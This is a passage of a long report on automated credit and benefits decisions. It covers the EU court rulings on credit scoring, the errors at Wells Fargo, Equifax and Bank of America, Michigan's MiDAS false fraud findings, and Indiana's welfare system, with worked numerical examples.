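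A later version of the paper, *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, also finds that the systems made credit and house prices in different places move together more closely. Lenders that had used their own standards were now using the same ones. A model that assesses loans one at a time can miss the risk this creates. It may correctly predict that a borrower can manage a larger mortgage at today's house prices, but if every lender offers larger mortgages, buyers bid prices up, and the next borrower needs an even larger one.

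Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that about two thirds of American mortgages made in 2023 went through one of the two systems, including many that the lender did not sell directly to Fannie or Freddie. A bad rule in either system would affect borrowers at many banks at once, and an applicant who tried a second bank might well face the same rule.

### Do people make better decisions?

The best evidence comes from a randomized experiment on car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters with an algorithm and found that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. If 1,000 loans from human underwriters produced 100 defaults, 1,000 from the algorithm would produce about 93.

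The experiment covered 140,000 applications, according to an earlier version of the paper by Jansen and colleagues. Because applications were randomly assigned to the algorithm or a human, easier cases don't explain the algorithm's results. But the loans it underwrote also had higher interest rates, so part of the extra profit came from borrowers who paid more. The result shows that the algorithm was better for the lender, but not necessarily for applicants.

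*Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people did much worse, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. This raises doubts about the usual division of labour, in which software handles the easy cases and refers the hard ones to a person, because people in this experiment added least on the hard cases.

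One explanation for the gap is that people struggle to combine many details. Another is that underwriters have interests of their own, and the gap was wider at underwriting thresholds where these were likely to conflict with the lender's. In a discussion of the paper, Indarte (2021) describes these as the cases where the gains from strategic manipulation are highest. For example, if a car loan qualifies for better terms at an income of $3,000 a month, an underwriter who wants to close the deal and has some latitude in what to count may find a way to reach $3,000. If incentives are the main problem, a lender could improve its human decisions by changing how it pays and supervises people.

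The experiment compared human underwriters with software, so it does not show whether a loan officer should be able to overrule the software. An officer with that power starts with the software's answer and departs from it only in some cases. A lender could fairly easily check the cases where officers approve applicants the software would have refused. In the earlier example, about 8 percent of applicants with 165 points should default. If officers approve 1,000 of them and only 30 default, the officers are probably seeing something the scorecard misses. If 80 or more default, the reviews add little besides cost. The lender can't make the same check when an officer refuses someone the software would have approved, because nobody sees whether that person would have repaid.

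Lenders may also have reason to keep loan officers for unusual times. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei finds that lenders still vary widely in how much they automate car loans, and studies the COVID-19 pandemic for a possible explanation. During the pandemic, many American lenders let borrowers skip payments without reporting them as late. A model that scores applicants higher for a clean payment record could then rate someone who had lost her job as a reliable borrower. An officer might ask whether she was still working. But officers would need regular practice to be useful at such times, and they get little at a lender that has automated nearly everything.

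### What Upstart counts as fully automated

Upstart, an American company that arranges loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions, uses machine-learning models to assess borrowers. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Upstart (2026) says that more than 90 percent of its loans are fully automated. It arranged a record 574,089 loans that quarter. The automated share was 91 percent in the same quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*.

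Upstart counts a personal loan as automated if the company requires no human involvement from the first rate request to the final payout. For a car loan, only the steps up to approval must be automated, so someone can still handle the paperwork afterwards. The definition covers only Upstart's own involvement, so work by a car dealer or a partner bank's staff need not affect the figure. Upstart leaves out its revolving credit line, Cash Line, because customers can draw on it repeatedly after a single approval.

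Upstart calculates its rate as a share of the loans it arranges, so the rate excludes people who were refused or gave up. A health insurer's auto-adjudication rate, by contrast, normally includes denials. Suppose a lender makes 90 loans automatically and another 30 after an employee checks the borrower's documents. Its rate is 75 percent. If half of those 30 borrowers withdraw, the rate rises to 86 percent, even though the lender still makes only 90 loans automatically.

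The overall automation rate also counts each loan equally, whatever its size. Upstart said on its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that a little more than 25 percent of its home loans were fully automated that quarter. Small personal loans can keep the overall rate above 90 percent while people still work on most home loans.

### When the score is the decision

When a lender buys a credit score from another company, the lender can argue that the score is only information, and the company can argue that the lender makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency.

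A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what the agency held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of how it was calculated. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The German credit agency SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so the dispute was about whether a score could be a "decision". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that it can be, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

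The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, applicants would generally be unable to get the explanation they were entitled to, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the bank usually did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Credit scoring can continue after the ruling because the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The applicant must then be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's data protection law contained a valid exception. The German court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score but not its calculation.

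By the same reasoning, a bank could not solve the problem just by having an officer sign refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

### Explaining a refusal

In the next dispute, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the credit assessment company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the customer had to go to court again to enforce that decision.

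The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. A company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell the card applicant with 165 points that she would have been approved if she had used less than 30 percent of her credit limits.

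If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot set a general rule that such material be withheld from customers.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision, but it does not restrict automated decisions as such. Under the regulation that implements the act, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. A 2003 law also dealt with consumers' access to their credit reports and scores, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Scores*.

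With a scorecard, a lender can find the reasons by counting the points an applicant lost. The applicant with 165 points was 20 short of the maximum for card use and 15 short for the length of her credit history, so her card balances are the first reason. This tells her what to change but, unlike the explanation the CJEU suggested, need not tell her by how much. A machine-learning model may have no fixed points to count, because the effect of one attribute can depend on several others. The lender then has to estimate which attributes mattered most, and different methods can produce different reasons.

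An explanation is most useful for finding isolated errors. An applicant who learns that the lender counted two late payments can point out that she made none. She still can't tell whether a program made the same mistake with thousands of others, a question that a later fault in the credit bureau Equifax's scores might have raised for her. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet also hand over a list of the scores it produced by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored the customer. The customer could have used that list to check whether the company had treated similar people alike.

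## Three errors in banks' automated decisions

Systemic errors at three American financial companies had different causes. Wells Fargo's software miscalculated a fee. Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores, and the lenders' own systems processed them correctly. Bank of America's software worked as the bank intended, but regulators later found that the rule it applied was unlawful.

### Wells Fargo's attorneys' fees

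A borrower who falls behind on a mortgage may keep the home if the lender modifies the loan, for instance by cutting the interest rate or allowing more time to repay. The US Treasury's Home Affordable Modification Program gave mortgage companies incentives to modify loans for eligible borrowers. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, had their own requirements. Wells Fargo used software to test whether a borrower qualified. The test included foreclosure attorneys' fees, up to an allowed maximum.

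Wells Fargo told investors in its *Form 10-Q* (2018), a quarterly report, that the tool overstated those fees. The filing doesn't explain where the fees enter the test, but a much simpler, invented test shows how an inflated fee can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose the lender adds the fees to the borrower's debt and offers a modification only if the new monthly payment is at most 30 percent of her monthly income. She earns $2,100 a month, so her limit is $630. On the easiest terms available, each $1,000 of debt costs her $3 a month.

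| | Correct fee | Inflated fee |
|---|---|---|
| Loan and missed payments | $207,000 | $207,000 |
| Attorneys' fees | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Total debt | $209,000 | $211,000 |
| New monthly payment | $627 | $633 |
| Result (limit $630) | Pass | Fail |

She loses the modification over $3 a month. With the same debt, someone earning $2,500 would pass at either fee and someone earning $1,800 would fail. A tool could therefore inflate the fee in many cases but change the result in only a few, so the number of refusals might look normal. Borrowers also had little chance of noticing the error. Wells Fargo never charged them the inflated fees, so the wrong amount didn't appear on any bill.

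When the bank first disclosed the error in mid-2018, it said it had wrongly refused or failed to offer a modification to about 625 customers and had foreclosed on about 400 of them. A few months later it raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. Some of these borrowers might have fallen behind again even with a modification.

The count rose because the bank widened its review. An internal review had found a calculation error affecting accounts in foreclosure between 13 April 2010 and 2 October 2015, when the bank corrected it. (The bank first gave the correction date as 20 October.) The wider review found related errors in the maximum fees for certain accounts, which affected foreclosures from 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. The later count also covers FHA loans and repayment plans, which the bank had not mentioned at first.

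In this example, correcting one error might leave a related one in place. Suppose the maximum allowed fee is $2,000, but the tool ignores it and adds the attorneys' full bill of $4,000. A programmer then makes the tool apply the maximum. If the tool's list of maximums wrongly gives $3,500 for her state, her payment comes to $631.50 and she still fails.

WBK's *Litigation Developments*, a law firm's summary, reports that the bank detected the error twice before fixing it comprehensively in 2018. A correction to the program in 2015 helped borrowers the bank had not yet assessed, but not those it had already refused. The first public disclosure came nearly three years after that correction.

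In 2018 the bank sent some homeowners an apology and $5,000 to $15,000, and offered free mediation to those who wanted more. Borrowers sued, arguing that their standard mortgage contracts required the bank to tell them that modifications were available. In his *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California limited the class to people who had lost their homes. The court could measure each of their losses by their equity in the house, but other borrowers' losses would have needed individual inquiries. Alsup counted at least eight other lawsuits over the same error.

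The bank settled for $18.5 million in 2020, according to *Wells Fargo Loan Modification Lawsuit*, a page by the borrowers' lawyers, Gibbs Mura, who put the class at more than 500 people. WBK gives a range of $14,000 to $116,502 per borrower. The *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Supplement Class Settlement* (2021) refers to new class members identified after the first settlement, and a second settlement added $21.8 million. The total of $40.3 million, reported by Shaak in *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers*, was about five times what the bank had first set aside for the error.

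### Equifax's wrong scores

Between 17 March and 6 April 2022, Equifax sold lenders some incorrect credit scores. Equifax (2022) blamed a "coding issue" on an old server that it was about to replace with a cloud system. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, found that Equifax had put "test code" into the live environment of a server that ran scoring models.

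The fault affected the scores Equifax calculated and some credit attributes, which are summary figures such as the number of late payments. It didn't change the information in people's credit reports.

Suppose an applicant's score should be 690 and the fault lowers it to 665. She applies to three lenders, whose minimum scores are 650, 680 and 700. The lender with the 680 minimum wrongly refuses her, although its software applies its rule correctly. The other two decide as they would have with the right score.

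None of the three is likely to notice the error. A score of 665 is plausible, so it passes any check for missing or impossible values. A lender usually can't recalculate a score it bought, because it doesn't have the formula. Testing its own software more carefully would only confirm that 665 is below 680. The lender might spot the problem if it also bought a score from another bureau and the two disagreed by more than usual. The applicant could get a copy of her credit report, but she would find it accurate.

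Estimates of the scale differ. The Wall Street Journal, citing bank executives and unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the fault affected millions of consumers, while Equifax said the "vast majority" of scores had not shifted, according to Fortune (2022). Freddie Mac, the mortgage buyer, told its clients that about 12 percent of the scores released in those three weeks might be wrong, as KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reports. If so, the two statements could both be true, since most scores would be right but a bureau of Equifax's size could still have sent out millions of wrong ones. National Mortgage News, covering the CFPB's later action, puts the number of people with wrong scores at several hundred thousand.

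Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a score shift of 25 points or more, and that only a small number may have received a different credit decision. The 25-point threshold is a poor measure of harm, because an applicant two points above a cutoff can be refused after losing three, while someone with an excellent score can lose 25 and still be approved. Many lenders also charge more to people with lower scores, so a wrong score can be expensive even for someone who gets the loan. The Washington Times (2022) reports that some customers received wrong interest rates and others were rejected. Counting the changed decisions would require running the corrected scores through each lender's rules.

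Equifax's statement gives the date of the fix but not how the company noticed the fault. Freddie Mac alerted its clients on 1 June, eight weeks after the fix. Equifax published its statement on 2 August, the day of the Wall Street Journal's report. An applicant refused in March could have waited more than four months for a public explanation.

Fixing the server didn't undo the refusals. Equifax said it had been giving lenders updated scores, but each lender then had to find the applications it had decided using the old scores and decide them again. Equifax advised consumers who thought the fault might have affected them to contact the lender, but they had no easy way of knowing whether their scores had been wrong. By then some had probably borrowed elsewhere on worse terms or given up on a purchase.

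The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) required Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty for the wrong scores and for long-running failures in handling disputes. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. According to the order, Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month, and for most disputes about debts it asks the company that supplied the information whether it is right. That company replies with a two-digit code, which Equifax accepts without review in the vast majority of cases.

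The CFPB also found that when Equifax handled an individual dispute, it had no process for considering whether the supplier of the information had a systemic problem. If a bank wrongly reported 5,000 customers as late on their payments, Equifax might receive hundreds of similar complaints and send each one back to that bank. A company can therefore receive many complaints about the same error without treating them as evidence of a systemic problem. These disputes concern the contents of credit reports, however, so they would not have exposed the scoring fault of 2022.

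### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states through prepaid debit cards. If a cardholder reported a transaction she had not made, the law required the bank to investigate and normally to answer her within ten business days. Until late September 2020, an investigator might compare the transaction's location with her home address, check the cash machine's camera footage or contact her for more information.

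Reports of this kind surged in the summer of 2020. Some were false. Criminals who had obtained benefits tried to get paid again by claiming that someone had stolen the money, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing*. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated fraud filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank decided without further investigation that no error had occurred, and generally froze the account.

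A cardholder could end up worse off for reporting a theft. Suppose a thief takes $600 from her account and leaves $1,000. If her report meets one of the indicators, the bank refuses to return the $600 and freezes the account. She then can't use the $1,000, and the bank rejects her next benefit payment because a frozen account can't accept deposits.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) says the bank knew, or should have known, before it started that the filter would wrongly reject some reports. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The volume was a real difficulty, but the bank could have used the filter to choose which reports its staff should investigate first, instead of treating a reason for suspicion as a final decision.

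Until June 2021 the bank relied on the filter alone to reject about 188,000 reports from people the order classes as affected. Many went weeks without their benefits, and some went months. Some missed phone and utility bills, and others faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. In California the bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 old reports it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

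Customers in California whose accounts were wrongly frozen had great difficulty reaching anyone who could help. The bank generally told them to prove their identity again to the state's unemployment agency, but it had not warned the agency about the filter. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per staff member. In August it answered and resolved 1 percent of calls. Until March 2021 the bank made exceptions only for customers whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

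The bank did find one fault in the filter by itself. From 4 October to 2 December 2020 the system failed to freeze the accounts it had flagged, and around 17 December the bank noticed and froze most of them. It was evidently checking whether the filter worked as intended, which the Swedish auditors found agencies also did well. The bank was much slower to act on months of phone complaints from people the filter had wrongly rejected.

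On 18 March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself. It kept using the filter's results alone to reject reports until 8 June. Until at least December 2021, it returned the money it had taken back from Californians only if they asked it to reconsider.

On 14 July 2022, the CFPB announced a $100 million penalty against the bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced one of $125 million (OCC, 2022). The bank accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. It had to compensate people for the transactions it had wrongly refused to cover and pay them a lump sum for the time they had been locked out. Those with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The order excluded anyone whom a state found ineligible for benefits,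 so the 188,000 reports may include some from people who were not entitled to the money.

The CFPB also prohibited the bank from rejecting such a report, or freezing an unemployment card account, solely because of an automated filter. The bank may still use a filter, but it has to consider all the relevant information, including its own records, before it decides.

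## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. MiDAS made these findings without human review until August 2015. The agency later re-examined nearly 63,000 findings from that period and reversed about 70 percent of them.

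### Why Michigan bought MiDAS

Unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's auditor general then found that the agency had failed to catch overpayments and fraud. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) puts the cost at $260 million. The agency was still using a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017).

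The state hired FAST Enterprises, a software company, to build the $47 million replacement and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, to manage the project. CSG also advised the agency on catching fraud. The fullest account of that advice is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit brought by five claimants. CSG thought agency staff were too reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalties harsh, and it wanted the agency's questionnaire to offer fewer answers that would clear a claimant.

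But CSG also recommended that the form state plainly that it was about fraud, and that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. The agency's new form did not explain the accusation or warn that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding, and the agency let MiDAS issue findings without an examiner's review. Even CSG's version would have favored the software's proposed decisions, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

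### From a mismatch to a debt

MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply if she had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if she used paper. If she missed the deadline, the system found that she had knowingly misled the agency.

MiDAS evaluated claimants' replies using "logic trees", if/then rules written by the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of judging.

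MiDAS usually made its findings at night and then sent the claimant three documents. Two had the same title and form number but different contents. One of these explained why she had not qualified for the money, but neither explained why the agency thought she had lied. The third demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, with the higher rate for larger sums. If she did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand that included interest, and then intercepted her tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

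An agency might reasonably withhold a payment until the claimant answers a question. Treating silence as proof of intent is much harder to defend. Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier, so they had little reason to check for messages.

### Averaged wages

Benefits depended on weekly earnings, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. When the agency lacked weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly across all 13 weeks. CSG had recommended this for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

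Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first four weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. She claims $300 a week in benefits for the other nine weeks and truthfully reports no wages. Her employer reports $5,200 for the quarter, which averages $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden income in every week she claimed. The agency demands that she repay the $2,700 in benefits and pay a fourfold penalty of $10,800. Australia's Robodebt scheme later averaged income in a similar way.

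The agency notified Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. It demanded $362 for each week, a total of $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824. She argued that the identical amounts showed that her earnings had been averaged, but she later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

### Records the system could not read

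Some people had sent the agency the right information, but MiDAS did not use it. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, in Government Technology, describes records obtained by the Detroit Free Press that point to a fault in moving data from the old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had accurately reported quitting his job in August 2013, and the agency had denied him benefits for that reason. MiDAS then accused him of fraud. At his appeal in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud, and the judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system.

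Documents that arrived after the launch could go missing too. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, but it went into an archive that MiDAS could not read. As a result, someone could answer on time and still appear not to have responded.

CSG told the agency in May 2014 that documents supporting the converted cases were often no longer available. That September, CSG reported that cases from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload. The agency had added to the problem by using MiDAS to look back six years, to claims from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

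The agency would neither confirm nor deny the import fault. A spokesman called it "a very technical question" and said most of the leadership had changed. He promised an answer but never gave one. Wanda Stokes, who oversaw the agency from 2016, refused to say whether MiDAS was faulty or the state had used it improperly.

Averaging wages probably caused more of the false fraud findings than missing records did, at least in cases where staff played some part. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals in one group of these cases. Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and 7.5 percent came from information the agency already had but had received after the decision.

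### Notices that people did not see

Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers at the University of Michigan, said clients were getting letters demanding money but had never received the fraud finding that led to them. Some first learned of the finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, he said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*.

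Michelle Davison's fraud notice came back to the agency as undeliverable in November 2014. She gave the agency a new address that December, but it did not resend the questionnaire. Kristen Mendyk's notices also went to an old address, and the state collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who had chosen electronic notices, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and a year later it found her guilty of fraud. It demanded $34,475, including $7,095 for the alleged overpayment. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving letters in the account unread because she was no longer seeking benefits. Claimants had agreed to watch their accounts and keep their addresses up to date, so the agency was not to blame for every missed notice. But it demanded almost five times the alleged overpayment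 after she missed an email that, according to Cahoo, did not look important.

An audit found that the agency left about 90 percent of calls to its unemployment line unanswered during part of 2014, according to the Michigan House Democrats. State auditors also concluded that the agency's inadequate notices had kept people from appealing in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

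### Why 93 percent is not the overall rate

The best-known figure about MiDAS is a 93 percent error rate. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency first reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 did not involve fraud. This first review covered cases that the computer had decided alone and left those with some staff involvement for a second review, so the 93 percent rate does not come from a random sample.

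The final totals, which include the earlier reviews, come from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017), published by the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body.

| Findings covered | Number | Not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016: decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| Second review, to May 2017: some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
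| Final total: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final total: computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final total: both groups | 62,784 | 70% |
| State audit: fraud findings decided on appeal | Not stated | 92% |

If the 22,427 cases in the first review are all among the 40,195 decided by computer, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest. The 62,784 cases exclude another 4,955 that people had already settled by appealing. Depending on how those appeals ended, the share of all findings that failed was between 65 and 72 percent. (The final count is well above the original 53,633, and the agency's announcement does not explain the difference.)

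The auditor's figure comes from a different group, people whose appeals reached a judge. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reports that judges affirmed 8 percent of fraud findings. The other 92 percent include cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so some of those claimants may still have owed money. Judges affirmed only 21 percent of the agency's other decisions, which suggests its problems went beyond fraud findings.

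These percentages measure how often MiDAS's accusations failed. They are not the system's overall error rate, because they exclude the claims it handled without accusing anyone.

Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still not have been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversals in its latest review, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with its May figures, in which most reversals involved averaged wages, because an average can't show that someone was overpaid in a particular week. But the agency reversed those cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do, so it may have cleared some people who had hidden income.

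### How it came to light

The fault first came to light in appeals. By the summer of 2014, several judges had thrown out fraud findings because MiDAS had not read the evidence, but each ruling corrected only one person's case. The agency kept issuing automatic findings for fifteen months after Kester's hearing. Meanwhile, the backlog of unemployment appeals of all kinds grew to more than 26,000 by April 2015.

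Gray's project saw many clients with the same problem, and he and a colleague sent a report to the US Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes. FOX 17, a local television station, ran a series on people accused by the system, and claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a legal group in Detroit, brought a federal lawsuit. These pressures came close together, so it is hard to say which led the agency to turn off automatic fraud findings on 7 August 2015. The state's audit of MiDAS came out the following February. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit's findings and had already started on most of the recommendations.

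Turning off the system did not correct the existing findings. The agency carried out its first review with the Department of Labor. After the 93 percent figure became public, Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called for a review of every case. In January 2017, the agency announced that it would examine the rest (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017).

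Levin also wanted an audit of the fund that received the penalties and interest. It had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Because false fraud findings brought in money, the state had less reason to notice them than errors that lost money. But the fund's growth does not prove that the agency wanted false findings, and some of the penalties were presumably valid.

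### Refunds and reforms

The parties settled the federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, in early 2017. The state agreed to suspend collection of debts arising from the automated system's findings and to review those findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) explains that the state would also send fraud decisions by post as well as email, use wage records that it could tie to particular weeks, and wait for an appeal to finish before collecting. The agency said the agreement largely confirmed changes it had made since 2015. Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

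By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million, and the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2017). The State of Michigan said in *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) that the money went to nearly 40,000 people whose findings it had reversed. That number may include many who got nothing back. Among cases reviewed by May 2017, only 13 percent of reversals led to a refund. Often there was nothing to refund because the agency had never collected the penalty.

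A refund also did little for someone who had already lost a home or gone bankrupt. About 3,000 people sought compensation for such losses in a state lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Michigan's Court of Appeals dismissed the case in 2017, but the claimants appealed. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement, an average of about $6,700 per person before legal fees.

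### What the courts decided about due process

The Constitution requires a state to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes their property. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) that the claimants had adequately alleged a violation of this requirement.

FAST and CSG then argued that automatic adjudication was a "myth", because agency staff had worked on most of the five claimants' files. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan was not persuaded, because staff used the same logic trees as the computer, and those rules required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply. The companies also argued that the agency alone had set the rules, and an agency witness agreed. The court still let the case against them continue, because FAST had built the system and CSG had managed the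 project. In 2021 the court held that the forms did not adequately tell claimants that the agency suspected them of fraud.

Two agency supervisors won on appeal in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). By then the district court had refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the evidence showed that the state had not cut off ongoing benefits for the four claimants remaining in the appeal. The state had sent them notices with a right to appeal, and took their money months or years later. The judges found no earlier case that clearly made such a procedure unlawful, so they held that the supervisors were immune from the claim without deciding whether the notices violated the Constitution.

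### From MiDAS to MiUI

After August 2015, trained staff made every fraud finding, but the agency kept using MiDAS. A later state audit, described by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that the agency had programmed the system incorrectly and calculated penalties too low at least 49 percent of the time, so it may have missed $840 million. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to replace what it called antiquated technology.

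In 2022 the agency chose the consultancy Deloitte to build a new system for more than $78 million over ten years and expected it to be fully working in 2025, according to Iosco News' *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*. The system, called MiUI, launched on 9 November 2026 after a week-long shutdown to transfer records. State officials want it to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complex claims, according to Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026).

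The first days of MiUI, the state's new unemployment system, were a small test of that approach. Claimants must now confirm every week, instead of every two, that they still qualify. Some may get a notice that they are late because of the new schedule or the shutdown. According to *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (Daily Press, 2026), the agency expects to excuse most of them and will review each case individually, but it urges workers to answer any questionnaire promptly. Jason Palmer, the agency's director, said staff "will be working through that" (CBS News, *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*).

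The agency has again moved years of claimants' records into a new system. After the 2013 transfer, problems took about half a year to appear in judges' decisions, so a smooth launch is still weak evidence that the records arrived intact.

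## Benefits systems in Indiana, Arkansas and Tennessee

Michigan's MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. In Indiana, a missing document could end someone's benefits even if they had sent it. Arkansas used an algorithm to set how many hours of help disabled people got at home, and Tennessee's Medicaid software failed to load records the state already had.

### Indiana replaces the caseworker

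Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America, and from late 2004 his officials planned a replacement modelled on one in Texas. People would apply online or by phone instead of meeting a caseworker, and the state would decide eligibility centrally rather than in county offices. In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and its partners for call centres and a paperless document system. *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Justice David, 2016), the Indiana Supreme Court's opinion in the dispute that followed, describes this history.

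In the twelve pilot counties, the call centres struggled and decisions came late from the start. The state still extended the system to 59 of its 92 counties. In March 2009 it sent IBM a list of 36 problems. These included wrongly categorised scans, inaccurate data and letters that never reached clients, any of which could make it look as if applicants had failed to cooperate when they had not.

Applicants had to submit as many as 20 to 30 documents, such as bank statements, identity cards and utility bills, and the agency rejected the application if even one was missing, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group whose Indiana branch sued the state in 2008. Suppose an applicant sends 25 documents and the scanning staff misfile 1 percent of everything they handle. The chance that all 25 reach her file is

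0.99^25 ≈ 0.78

About 22 percent of such applicants would therefore have at least one document missing from their file, even though they had all sent everything. The worker who opens the file can't tell whether a bank statement was misfiled or never arrived. A caseworker who had accepted the statement in person might have remembered it.

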